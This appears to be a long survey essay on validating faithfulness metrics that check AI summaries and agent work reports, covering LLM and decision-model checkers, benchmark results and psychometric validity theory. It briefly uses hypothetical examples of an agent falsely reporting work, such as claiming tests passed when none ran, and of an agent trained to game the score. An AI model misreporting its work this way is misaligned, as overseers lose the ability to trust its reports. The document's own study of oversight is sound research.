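In 2026 several companies released *decision models*, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each, but write no text. They are much cheaper than LLM judges. Do Rosario and Atef paid about 5 cents per thousand claims for Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, and $8.93 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

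Decision models now lead the main public ranking of checkers. LLM-AggreFact has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets with human labels, and it ranks checkers by their average balanced accuracy across the datasets. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give the five highest published averages on November 15, 2026:

| Decision model | Company | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5% |
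| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5% |

Their own product, GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose LLM, scored 79.51%. Its 95% confidence interval, 78.5% to 80.5%, includes the top four, so the order within the table means little. On a tenth of the claims, the general-purpose LLM alone did about as well, scoring 79.6% to GauntletScore's 80.0%. The older approach isn't far behind. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck averages 77.4%.

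Decision models may be poorly suited to checking some claims about agents. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with sixteen other judges on a wider range of tasks. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when judges could read the verdict directly from the text, but fell behind when they had to derive it, as in mathematics, code and logic. Checking a claim about an agent can also require a small derivation, such as counting edits across a log.

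### Choices that change a verdict

A metric includes a model and decisions about how to split the text, where to look for evidence, how to combine the results and where to set the threshold. Two people who make these decisions differently can run the same model on the same summary and get different verdicts.

**Splitting.** Checking smaller pieces tends to catch more errors. One LLM-AggreFact dataset pairs full news articles with multi-sentence summaries, only 57 of which are unfaithful. One of GauntletScore's decision models, used alone on whole summaries, caught 21 of the 57, while the full system caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson examined the 15 items in this dataset that only the full system got right, and found that eight depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. But a system that requires support for every part can be too strict. On a dataset of Wikipedia claims, GauntletScore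 passed 71% of the supported claims, while the single model passed 88%. Many of the extra rejections were fair paraphrases or claims with one trivial detail missing from the source.

The way a summary is split into claims can also change its score, even if no judgement changes. If a program divides "The agent edited three files" into "The agent edited files" and "There were three of them", the false summary has two supported claims out of three, and its average rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The all-claims rule gives 0 either way. Claims can lose context when they are separated, such as what "it" refers to in "It changed three files".

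**Finding evidence.** FactCC uses the whole document and SummaC uses one sentence at a time. For records that exceed a model's input limit, some metrics retrieve the passages most similar to each claim and check only those. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, then keep the best result for each summary sentence and average over the sentences:

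summary score = (1/*m*) × Σⱼ maxₖ *M*(*s*ⱼ, *d*ⱼₖ)

*M* is any metric, *s*ⱼ is one of the *m* summary sentences and *d*ⱼₖ is one of the passages retrieved for it. Taking the maximum makes sense if one good passage can support a sentence, but not for a claim like "ran no tests", where one passage that records a test should outweigh all the others.

**Combining scores.** The formula above takes a maximum over passages and an average over sentences. Reporting one score for many summaries requires a third rule. *MuninAI* (2026), a system that research groups can run on their own computers, calculates the share of supported claims in each answer and then averages those shares. Pooling all the claims instead would give long answers more weight. If one answer has 3 supported claims out of 3 and another has 10 out of 20, the average over answers is 75%, but the pooled figure is 57%.

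GauntletScore is stricter in that it passes a claim only if all the parts hold, but more lenient in that it counts a contradiction only when two of its models agree on one. In the fact-checking procedure in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a language model splits the claim, then receives the original claim, the parts and the evidence together and gives one overall verdict, with no formula for combining the parts. This keeps the context that splitting loses, but nobody can inspect the rule behind the verdict.

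A threshold of 0.5 is common, but it is only a convention, and changing it can improve a metric's results only to a limited extent. *MuninAI* tested MiniCheck on 120 labelled responses before using it, and required an AUC of at least 0.70. MiniCheck reached 0.95 on answers to questions, but only 0.71 and 0.72 on the other two kinds of text. Changing the threshold could not make it as good on those two as it is on answers.

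Checkers with the same accuracy can differ widely in how readily they flag a response as unfaithful. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,675 responses based on a source. Perplexity's Decider and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, but Decider missed 31.5% of the unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the faithful ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Do Rosario and Atef found a similar difference on 495 claims. Jev and GPT-6 Astra were statistically tied on balanced accuracy, but Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra accepted 28.

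An overseer who would otherwise not open the log should usually prefer the stricter checker, because no one will catch an error the checker misses, whereas a false alarm only takes time to review. Hobbs and Hinson disagree, arguing that false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. Their concern is serious at GPT-6 Sol's rate, which would send more than a quarter of faithful responses to a person unnecessarily.

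Users can move the threshold only if the checker supplies a usable probability, as decision models do. OpenAI doesn't release token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so Do Rosario and Atef had only its yes-or-no answers. They used Jev's probabilities to decide which claims to pass on to Astra, and the combination matched Astra's accuracy at about a third of the cost. But passing on the same share of claims at random did just as well, which suggests that the probabilities were a weak guide to which of Jev's verdicts were wrong. Li and colleagues had more success with the same idea. On 1,610 pairs of texts, their combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6.

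The way researchers choose a threshold can also inflate the result. Do Rosario and Atef used a threshold to decide which claims to pass on. The combination scored 75.8% when they chose the threshold using the same claims they tested it on, and 74.1% when they chose it using different claims. This 1.7-point difference is larger than the gap between the first and fifth decision models on LLM-AggreFact.

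## What construct validity requires of a faithfulness score

A faithfulness metric can return a score without measuring faithfulness. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety.

Faithfulness is easier to observe than anxiety, since a careful reader can check a short summary of a short article claim by claim. But nobody will check a summary of a 13-million-token run that way, and readers can disagree about how much a record implies. So an overseer usually has to infer faithfulness from indirect evidence, as a psychologist infers anxiety.

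### A network of expected relations

The older way to validate a test was to correlate it with a *criterion*, an independent measure of the same quality. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, pointed out that the criterion may be no better than the test. In one of their examples, a psychologist wants to know whether counting the dots in a test figure is a sign of "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid because, though easygoing, he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. That is no better evidence of rigidity than counting dots, so the disagreement doesn't show that the test is wrong. Similarly, if someone only skims an agent's log before labeling its summary, the label may be no better evidence of faithfulness than the metric's score.

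Cronbach and Meehl proposed instead to define a quality by its place in a *nomological network*, a set of expected relations between the quality, other qualities and observable things. Suppose scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find a correlation of 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and almost none with social class or career aims, which should both be related to ambition. The low correlations matter as much as the high ones because they count against the ambition explanation.

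A network for faithfulness would include relations like these. Correcting a false claim makes a summary more faithful, while rewording a claim without changing its meaning makes no difference. Deleting the log entry that supports a claim makes the summary less faithful, even though the summary hasn't changed. Users dispute unfaithful claims more often than faithful ones.

People also have to agree on the network. If one psychologist counts repressed hostility as aggression and another counts only open assault, the same evidence can convince the first but not the second that a test measures aggression. Developers who disagree about which inferences from a log to allow would likewise disagree about whether a metric measures faithfulness.

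A metric could eventually deserve more trust than the human labels used to develop it. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer, which people first valued because its readings roughly matched what felt hot. It then proved more regular than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists later explained why heat makes mercury expand. A faithfulness metric would need similar independent support. For example, when it disagreed with the labels, rechecking the record would have to show that the metric was usually right.

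### Evidence for an interpretation and a use

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of a score's meaning and the actions people base on it, not of the test. He described two main threats to validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow. A metric that checked only names and numbers would have this fault, because it would pass the summary "All tests passed" when no tests had been run. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the score also depends on something other than the quality being measured. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with difficult wording, which gives poor readers lower scores than their knowledge deserves. A metric that rewarded copying from the log would similarly give low scores to accurate summaries in plain English.

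Messick also wanted the way a test combines its parts to match the structure of the quality it measures. He criticised an analysis of a mathematics placement test for not examining the test's total score, which let a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another. The average claim score has the same problem, because supported claims can make up for unsupported ones. The all-claims rule avoids this.

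The most disputed part of Messick's account is that it includes consequences. He thought a harmful result makes a score invalid only if the harm comes from a fault in the measurement. Suppose an overseer approves dangerous work after seeing a high score. If the metric passed a false claim, the harm counts against the score's validity. If every claim was true but the summary left out the danger, the harm came from treating faithfulness as enough to justify approval.

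The joint standards of three American education and psychology associations also define validity in terms of interpreting scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends treating interpretation and use as a single idea. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this combines two incompatible concerns, a score's meaning and its use, which need different methods. Separating them is useful for oversight, because the first four premises of the argument for relying on a high score concern the score's meaning and the fifth concerns its use.

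Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned the approach into a procedure. The tester writes down every inference between the observed performance and the final decision, then checks whether each is plausible. According to *The interpretation-use argument*, this reveals gaps and shows which evidence to collect.

### Whether faithfulness causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. They advised researchers to study how the attribute affects the score rather than how it relates to other attributes.

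Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, supports the definition by arguing that a correlation can't establish what a test measures, because almost everything in psychology correlates with everything else to some extent. It also distinguishes validity, which is a property like truth, from validation, which is the work of finding out whether a test is valid. Borsboom thinks other theorists confused the two and loaded so many questions onto validity that the theory "collapses under its own weight".

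A metric can agree with human labels even if faithfulness has no effect on its scores. Suppose a weak model wrote all the unfaithful summaries in a test set and a strong model wrote all the faithful ones. A metric that measured only fluency could then agree closely with the labels. But it would fail when a strong model wrote an unfaithful summary.

Borsboom's standard is lenient in other respects. He treats validity as all or nothing, and he allows that an unreliable test can be valid. An LLM judge that often changed its verdict between runs would still be valid if faithfulness had some effect on the verdicts. An overseer also needs to know how well the judge measures faithfulness, a question Borsboom leaves to other parts of measurement theory.

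His definition suits faithfulness better than it suits most psychological qualities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) rejects the definition for capabilities such as reasoning, because it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Faithfulness avoids this problem because it is a relation between two texts, and it is definite once people agree on what counts as support.

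Experimenters can also change a summary's faithfulness at will. Borsboom remarks that a psychologist who knew how to shift a man's attitude to the United Nations by a chosen amount would have the strongest possible evidence for a test of that attitude. No psychologist can do this, but anyone can make a summary false by changing "three files" to "four files". Changing the log and leaving the summary alone is even more informative, because if the score falls after someone removes the only test run from the log, the summary's wording can't be the reason.

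The three accounts differ more about what validity is than about how to test for it. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended experiments that change a quality and check whether the score changes with it. Their network helps identify which changes should affect the score. Kane's procedure covers the step from the score to a decision, which Borsboom deliberately leaves out.

### Tests for a faithfulness metric

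Psychologists have names for several kinds of evidence, and each suggests a test that a faithfulness metric should pass.

| Property | General meaning | Test for a faithfulness metric |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Scores vary little by chance | Repeated runs on the same summary and record give the same verdict |
| Content validity | The test covers the whole quality | The metric catches false claims about actions, outcomes and things not done, whether the record contradicts them or merely fails to support them |
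| Convergent validity | Scores agree with other evidence of the same quality | The score rises when someone corrects an error, and agrees with checkers that work differently |
| Discriminant validity | Scores don't follow other qualities | The score stays still under paraphrase, and doesn't rise when the writing becomes more fluent |
| Criterion validity | Scores match or predict an accepted outcome | Verdicts match those of experts who read the whole record, and flagged claims are the ones that agents later withdraw |
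| Consequential validity | Using the scores has the intended effects | Overseers who use the score miss no more serious errors than those who read the log |

Criterion validity is *concurrent* if the criterion is available at the same time as the score, and *predictive* if it comes later. Messick would not treat the last row as a separate type of validity, but the test is useful whatever it is called.

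A metric has to pass these tests together. One that gave every summary 0.8 would be perfectly reliable and unaffected by paraphrase, but its score also wouldn't change when someone corrected an error. A metric that reacted to every edit would register the correction, but its score would also change under paraphrase.

Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough limits on validity. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two have in common, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share therefore lies between 36% and 84%. A researcher could do the same for a faithfulness metric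 by replacing arithmetic knowledge with copying from the source and using summaries chosen so that copying and faithfulness are unrelated.

### MetricEval

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, turned several of these properties into statistics for text metrics. Their framework, MetricEval, assumes that an observed score *X* is the sum of a true score *T* and a random error *E*. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the systems under test:

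reliability = σ²(*T*) / σ²(*X*) = 1 − σ²(*E*) / σ²(*X*)

Nobody can observe *T* or *E*, so MetricEval estimates reliability in two ways. For *stability*, researchers run the metric twice on the same texts and correlate the results. For *internal consistency*, they use coefficient α, which is high when different test articles rank the systems similarly:

α = *J*/(*J* − 1) × (1 − Σ σ²(*Y*ⱼ) / σ²(*X*))

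Here *J* is the number of articles, *Y*ⱼ is a system's score on article *j*, and *X* is its total. Either estimate also gives the typical size of the random error:

σ(*E*) = σ(*X*) × √(1 − reliability)

For METEOR, a word-matching metric, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.38 and the internal consistency was 0.966. The typical error is therefore about 0.07, so a smaller difference between two systems means little.

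Unreliable labels also limit how good a metric can look. The correlation between the metric and the labels can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the metric's reliability is 0.8 and the labels' is 0.7, the ceiling is about 0.75, even if both measure the same thing.

Xiao and colleagues applied MetricEval to 16 metrics using SummEval, a set of 1,700 news summaries by 17 systems. Three experts had rated each summary for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency, which is SummEval's term for faithfulness. Most metrics were stable, but LLM judges were less stable, and some of them fell below the usual stability standard of 0.9.

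The experts agreed fairly well about faithfulness (Kendall correlations of 0.68 to 0.79). They had more trouble separating coherence from relevance. A single expert's ratings of those two qualities correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, almost as strongly as different experts' ratings of coherence alone (0.69 to 0.81). A metric trained on these ratings could also fail to separate the two qualities.

The automatic metrics separated the qualities less well. G-Eval prompts an LLM separately for each quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, its coherence score correlated 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings but 0.75 with both fluency and relevance. BARTScore also responded to all four qualities. SummaQA, a question-answering metric, responded only to faithfulness, though it correlated slightly less with the experts than G-Eval's faithfulness score did.

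Xiao and colleagues therefore consider SummaQA the more desirable metric for faithfulness. For news summaries like those in SummEval, an overseer might reasonably prefer G-Eval for its higher correlation. But language models now write fluently whether or not their claims are true, so a score that partly reflects fluency could mislead an overseer about the models' reports.

The case study's judge, GPT-4, is long out of date, and newer judges may separate the qualities better. Its reliability figures are for scores averaged over 100 articles, and the score for a single summary can be much noisier.

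### Validity in language-model benchmarks

Testing a metric requires a benchmark of labelled summaries, and benchmarks have validity problems of their own. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.524.

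About one benchmark in eight took its test items entirely from data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so good results don't predict how a model will handle harder numbers. News articles are similarly convenient for testing faithfulness metrics, because they are short and already come with summaries.

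Scores on different benchmarks can also rise together because larger models do better at nearly everything, even if the benchmarks don't measure the same capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined statistical models that reduce many benchmark scores to a few underlying capabilities. In one earlier analysis, the most important factor, labelled "comprehension", correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so a supposed capability can be little more than a proxy for size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, and allowed for measurement error. It fitted the data better than the usual factor models and predicted results on new benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws.

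Copying might play the same role for faithfulness metrics as size does for benchmarks. Several metrics could agree because they all give higher scores to summaries that reuse the source's words. One could test this with Kearns's approach by measuring how much each summary copies and checking whether the metrics still agree among summaries that copy equally.

Freiesleben recommends that developers first set out the network of expected relations, then build the tests, compare the scores with the predictions and resolve any conflicts. A conflict doesn't show whether the test or the theory is wrong, but Freiesleben suggests suspecting the benchmark first, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature. The cause is similarly unclear when correcting a claim doesn't change its faithfulness score. The metric may have failed, or the original claim may have been acceptable under the metric's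 standard of support.

### From a score to justified reliance

Kane's examples usually contain four inferences, which *Validation of educational assessments* explains in terms of medical training. An examiner turns a performance into a score, treats several scores as a sign of how the trainee performs in tests generally, takes that as a sign of performance with real patients, and bases a decision on it. Kane intended these as examples, and the chain should suit the use. Suppose a checker has passed all ten claims in an agent's work report, and an overseer wants to approve the work without opening the log. The overseer is making five inferences:

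1. The result is a proper one. The checker had the complete log, including the sub-agents' entries, and no claim got lost when it split the report.
2. The result isn't an accident of this run. Another run, or an equally good prompt, would have passed the same claims.
3. The log supports the claims that the checker passed. This needs the first two premises, that scores agree with sound judgement and do so because they respond to factual errors.
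4. What researchers learned about the checker on their test texts also applies to this long technical log, and to an agent whose developers may have trained it on the score. These are the third and fourth premises.
5. A report without false claims is enough for this decision, which is the fifth premise.

Small error rates can add up at the third step. The imaginary checker from the precision and recall example passed 920 claims, of which 10 (about 1.1%) were unfaithful. If errors occur independently at that rate, about 10% of ten-claim reports in which every claim passes contain at least one unfaithful claim.

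Strong evidence for one step can't make up for a gap in another. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* (2026) describes a checklist for assessing people learning to set up a surgical robot. Independent raters agreed on the scores, but the evidence that the scores reflected real practice was only partial. The evidence supported using the checklist to give trainees feedback, but not to accredit them. Similarly, a faithfulness score could be good enough to help an overseer decide which reports to check first, but not to replace the checking.

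### Whether this is too much to ask

An engineer might object that nobody can do all this before a product release. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, even among psychologists, few follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. The engineer might add that a metric only has to work, so if it flags the reports that users later complain about, it doesn't matter why.

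That is correct for a narrow use. Cronbach and Meehl agree that someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms needs just the correlation and a description of the conditions in which it held. People need an explanation when they apply the test to new situations, as overseers do whenever they get a new agent or give an old one an unfamiliar task.

The frameworks are also more flexible than the objection implies. Messick accepts that some evidence will be missing, if the rest makes a convincing case. A team choosing between two summarization prompts needs a much shorter argument than a team that plans to stop reading logs.

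Many of the tests are also cheap. Psychologists struggle to give the same people test after test, but as Freiesleben points out, running more benchmarks on the same language models is easy. Running more tests on the same metric is easy too. GPT-6 Astra cost do Rosario and Atef $8.93 per thousand claims, so a team could check a thousand claims before and after an edit for about $18.

The objection is stronger for human labels of long records. At 250 words a minute, a log of 200,000 tokens takes ten hours to read, so one expert would need 500 hours to read a test set of 50 such logs. Measuring agreement between two experts would double that.

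## Agreement with human judgement and the quality of the human labels

A high faithfulness score can replace a human check only if the metric's scores agree with sound human judgement. Researchers test this by running the metric on texts that people have already judged and comparing the results. They have tested BLEU this way for longer than any faithfulness metric. BLEU is a translation metric that counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference, and its agreement with human judgement varied a great deal depending on what researchers compared.

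### The record of BLEU

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Its method comes from medicine, where a trial of an AIDS drug may measure the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of how long they live. The German institute that assesses medical treatments takes such a substitute seriously only if reliable studies show that it has a correlation of roughly 0.70 or more with the real outcome. Reiter used the same cut-off and called a correlation of 0.85 or more high.

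By that standard, BLEU did reasonably well only when it scored whole translation systems, where most of the correlations were above 0.70. The correlations were poor for single translations. They were also poor for programs that generate text for other purposes, whether BLEU scored the programs or their individual texts. Reiter concluded that developers could use BLEU to weed out bad ideas while building a translation system. The evidence did not support using it on single texts, outside translation, or as the main proof that a new method works.

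Even for whole translation systems, BLEU's agreement with human judgement varied widely from year to year. An annual competition compared BLEU with human rankings of English–German news translation from 2007 to 2016. The correlation was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013, 0.22 in 2014 and 0.78 in 2016. (The competition switched from Spearman's to Pearson's correlation in 2014, which may explain part of that year's drop.) Reiter also found that hardly anyone had compared BLEU scores with the results when people used the texts. One paper had done so for whole systems, and all its correlations were low or negative.

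A high correlation can also depend on one very bad summarizer. Suppose people rate four summarizers 70, 71, 72 and 73, and a metric rates them 52, 50, 53 and 51. The correlation is 0. Adding a fifth summarizer that people rate 40 and the metric rates 30 raises the correlation to 0.99, although the metric still can't rank the four good summarizers correctly.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this effect in the results of the 2019 competition. They looked for outliers using only the human scores. For a system with human score *s*, they calculated

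*z* = (*s* − median) / MAD

MAD = 1.483 × the median of |*s* − median|

and removed the system if *z* was above 2.5 or below −2.5. (They used medians because an outlier distorts the mean and the standard deviation.) Two of the 22 English–German systems were outliers. Without them, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with its source, as faithfulness metrics do with summaries, fell from 0.92 to −0.01.

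Outliers can lower a metric's correlation with human judgement as well as raise it. In Gujarati–English translation, most metrics scored one outlying system too highly, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. That outlier was evidence of a fault in the metrics, so it makes sense to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

Developers mostly want to know which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. When two systems differed by 3 to 5 BLEU points, human judges found no significant difference between them about a quarter of the time. For each of the five main metrics in the comparison, more than half of its wrong decisions were shared by all of the other four, so agreement among several metrics is weaker evidence than it seems.

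### Ranking systems and checking one summary

The gap between BLEU's results for systems and for single texts follows from simple arithmetic, which applies equally to faithfulness metrics. Suppose summarizer A is unfaithful in 10% of its summaries and summarizer B in 30%. A metric flags 60% of unfaithful summaries and 30% of faithful ones. For 1,000 summaries from each:

| | Summarizer A | Summarizer B |
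|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries | 100 | 300 |
| Unfaithful and flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Faithful but flagged | 270 | 210 |
| All flags | 330 (33%) | 390 (39%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 46% |
| Unfaithful among those passed | 40 of 670 (6%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |

The metric correctly ranks A above B. But 82% of its flags on A are wrong, and when one of A's summaries passes, the chance that it is unfaithful falls only from 10% to 6%. This helps little when someone has one summary and is deciding whether to open the log.

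In general, if *u* is the share of a system's summaries that are unfaithful, *r* the share of unfaithful summaries that the metric flags, and *f* the share of faithful ones that it flags, then

flag rate = *f* + (*r* − *f*) × *u*

The flag rate rises with *u* whenever *r* is larger than *f*, even if only slightly. With enough summaries, a very weak metric can therefore rank systems perfectly.

This works only if *r* and *f* are the same for every system. Suppose B copies more of its source's wording, so the metric flags only 15% of B's faithful summaries. It then flags 285 of B's summaries and 330 of A's, which ranks B higher even though it is the worse summarizer.

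### Faithfulness benchmarks since 2021

Early tests of faithfulness metrics could confuse agreement with human judgement across systems and datasets with agreement among one system's summaries. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) collected human labels for 2,250 news summaries written by several systems. The summaries came from two standard datasets, CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries average three sentences, and XSum, whose summaries are one sentence long. Across all the summaries, scores from FEQA, a question-answering metric, rose with human judgement. Among summaries by one system on one dataset, there was almost no relation. The scores mostly reflected differences between systems and datasets, and were little help in telling one system's good summaries from its bad ones.

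Pagnoni and colleagues therefore reported partial correlations, which measure the relation that remains after allowing for the system and the dataset. All were low, and the highest was 0.27, for BERTScore, which compares a language model's numerical representations of the words in the summary and the article. FactCC scored 0.20, and the question-answering metrics QAGS and FEQA scored 0.06 and 0.00. ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, scored 0.14.

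*TRUE* (2022) argued that correlations over systems don't show how well a metric makes a yes-or-no decision about one text, so it tested metrics on single texts instead. It converted the labels in 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking claims to yes-or-no and measured each metric's AUC, which covers all thresholds. The best three metrics were a large entailment model (0.815), SummaC-ZS (0.814) and the question-answering metric Q² (0.807). BARTScore came next with 0.722. Averaging the scores of the top three raised the AUC to 0.860, which suggests that they made different mistakes.

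A metric can have a high AUC on each of several datasets even if no single threshold works for all of them. Suppose it scores faithful summaries 0.8 and unfaithful ones 0.6 in one dataset, but 0.4 and 0.2 in another. Its AUC is a perfect 1 on each. But a threshold of 0.5 passes every summary in the first dataset and flags every summary in the second, so the metric's balanced accuracy is 50% on both. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024), subtitled "When the AUC doesn't predict Accuracy", examines this problem using *TRUE*'s data.

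The choice of statistic can also change which metric looks best. *BUMP* (2022) measures how often a metric gives the unfaithful summary in a matched pair the lower score. Q² and FactCC did worst on this test, behind even ROUGE and BLEU, but ranking the metrics by AUC gave a different order.

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, found that metrics' progress on the benchmarks partly reflected the benchmarks' age. They combined nine datasets into one called AggreFact and sorted the summaries by the generation of system that wrote them. Of the 3,100 CNN/DailyMail test summaries, 2,166 came from the oldest generation, which made obvious errors such as repetition. The question-answering metric QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 80.3% on those summaries, but 61.6% on summaries from the newest systems. The average drop across metrics was about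 ten points, although the XSum results were more mixed. Metrics also needed higher thresholds on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, as in the invented example with two datasets.

The newest systems in AggreFact, BART, T5 and PEGASUS, are now long out of date. Its successor, LLM-AggreFact, mostly contains text by large language models. In early 2025 the leader on LLM-AggreFact was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a trained checker with an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%. By mid-November 2026 the best published average was 79.5%, a small gain given how much language models improved over that period. At 79.5%, the share of faithful claims wrongly flagged and the share of unfaithful claims missed add up to 41%, on average across the datasets. Progress may have been slow partly because some of the remaining disagreements between checkers and labels come from errors in the labels.

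### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, examined what an average score on LLM-AggreFact can hide. They ran five checkers on its 11 datasets, splitting one into four to make 14. The checkers were two general-purpose models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, along with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and two smaller versions of MiniCheck.

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo had the two highest scores, about one point apart. To see whether they flagged the same claims, Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. If each checker flags 100 claims and they share 66, this overlap is just under 50%. The overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. Developers who used these flags to study a system's errors would often be studying different errors depending on which checker they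 chose.

The two checkers also erred in different directions on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, though both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rates were almost exactly the reverse. AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail summaries are the part of the benchmark that most resembles an overseer's decision to accept or reject a summary, because a checker judges each summary as a whole. On these, GPT-4-turbo missed 71% of the unfaithful summaries and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B missed 70%.

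#### Misestimated error rates

These differences matter when someone uses a checker to estimate how often a system's summaries are unfaithful. The table gives the estimates for one system's summaries of dialogues. A summary counts as unfaithful if any of its sentences is unfaithful.

| | Balanced accuracy on this dataset | Sentences unfaithful | Summaries unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | 19.2% | 49.0% |
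| GPT-4-turbo | 68.5% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.3% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 72.1% | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 68.4% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 68.8% | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck have almost the same balanced accuracy, but one classifies a fifth of the summaries as unfaithful and the other nearly four fifths, compared with about half in the human labels. The direction of the error also varied with the dataset, so a checker that overestimates the share of unfaithful summaries on one kind of text could underestimate it on another.

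The checkers did somewhat better at ranking systems. On the eight datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs of systems wrong on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20% wrong. An error means that the checker found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. No checker reversed a significant difference, but most pairs were too similar for the labels to show one, so the checkers had few chances to reverse one.

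#### Correcting the estimates

If *r* and *f* are known, the flag-rate formula can be turned around to correct an estimate:

*u* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For summarizer A, this gives (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.10, which is right. Godbole and Jia tried the correction on RAGTruth, the dataset that they had split into four. It contains text that six language models wrote from given sources. They measured *r* and *f* on one model's output and used them to correct the estimates for the other five. They also tried two ways of choosing a new threshold from one model's output. The table shows the average error in the estimated rates, in percentage points:

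| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Formula | Threshold that gives the right error rate | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made things worse on three of the four parts, partly because the best model makes few errors, so its output gives a poor estimate of how often the checker catches them. Choosing the threshold that gave the right error rate for one model helped on all four. This is useful for tracking a system's overall error rate, but it doesn't make the checker right about any particular summary, because a checker that flags 10% of summaries when 10% are unfaithful could still be flagging the wrong ones.

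#### Where the checkers went wrong

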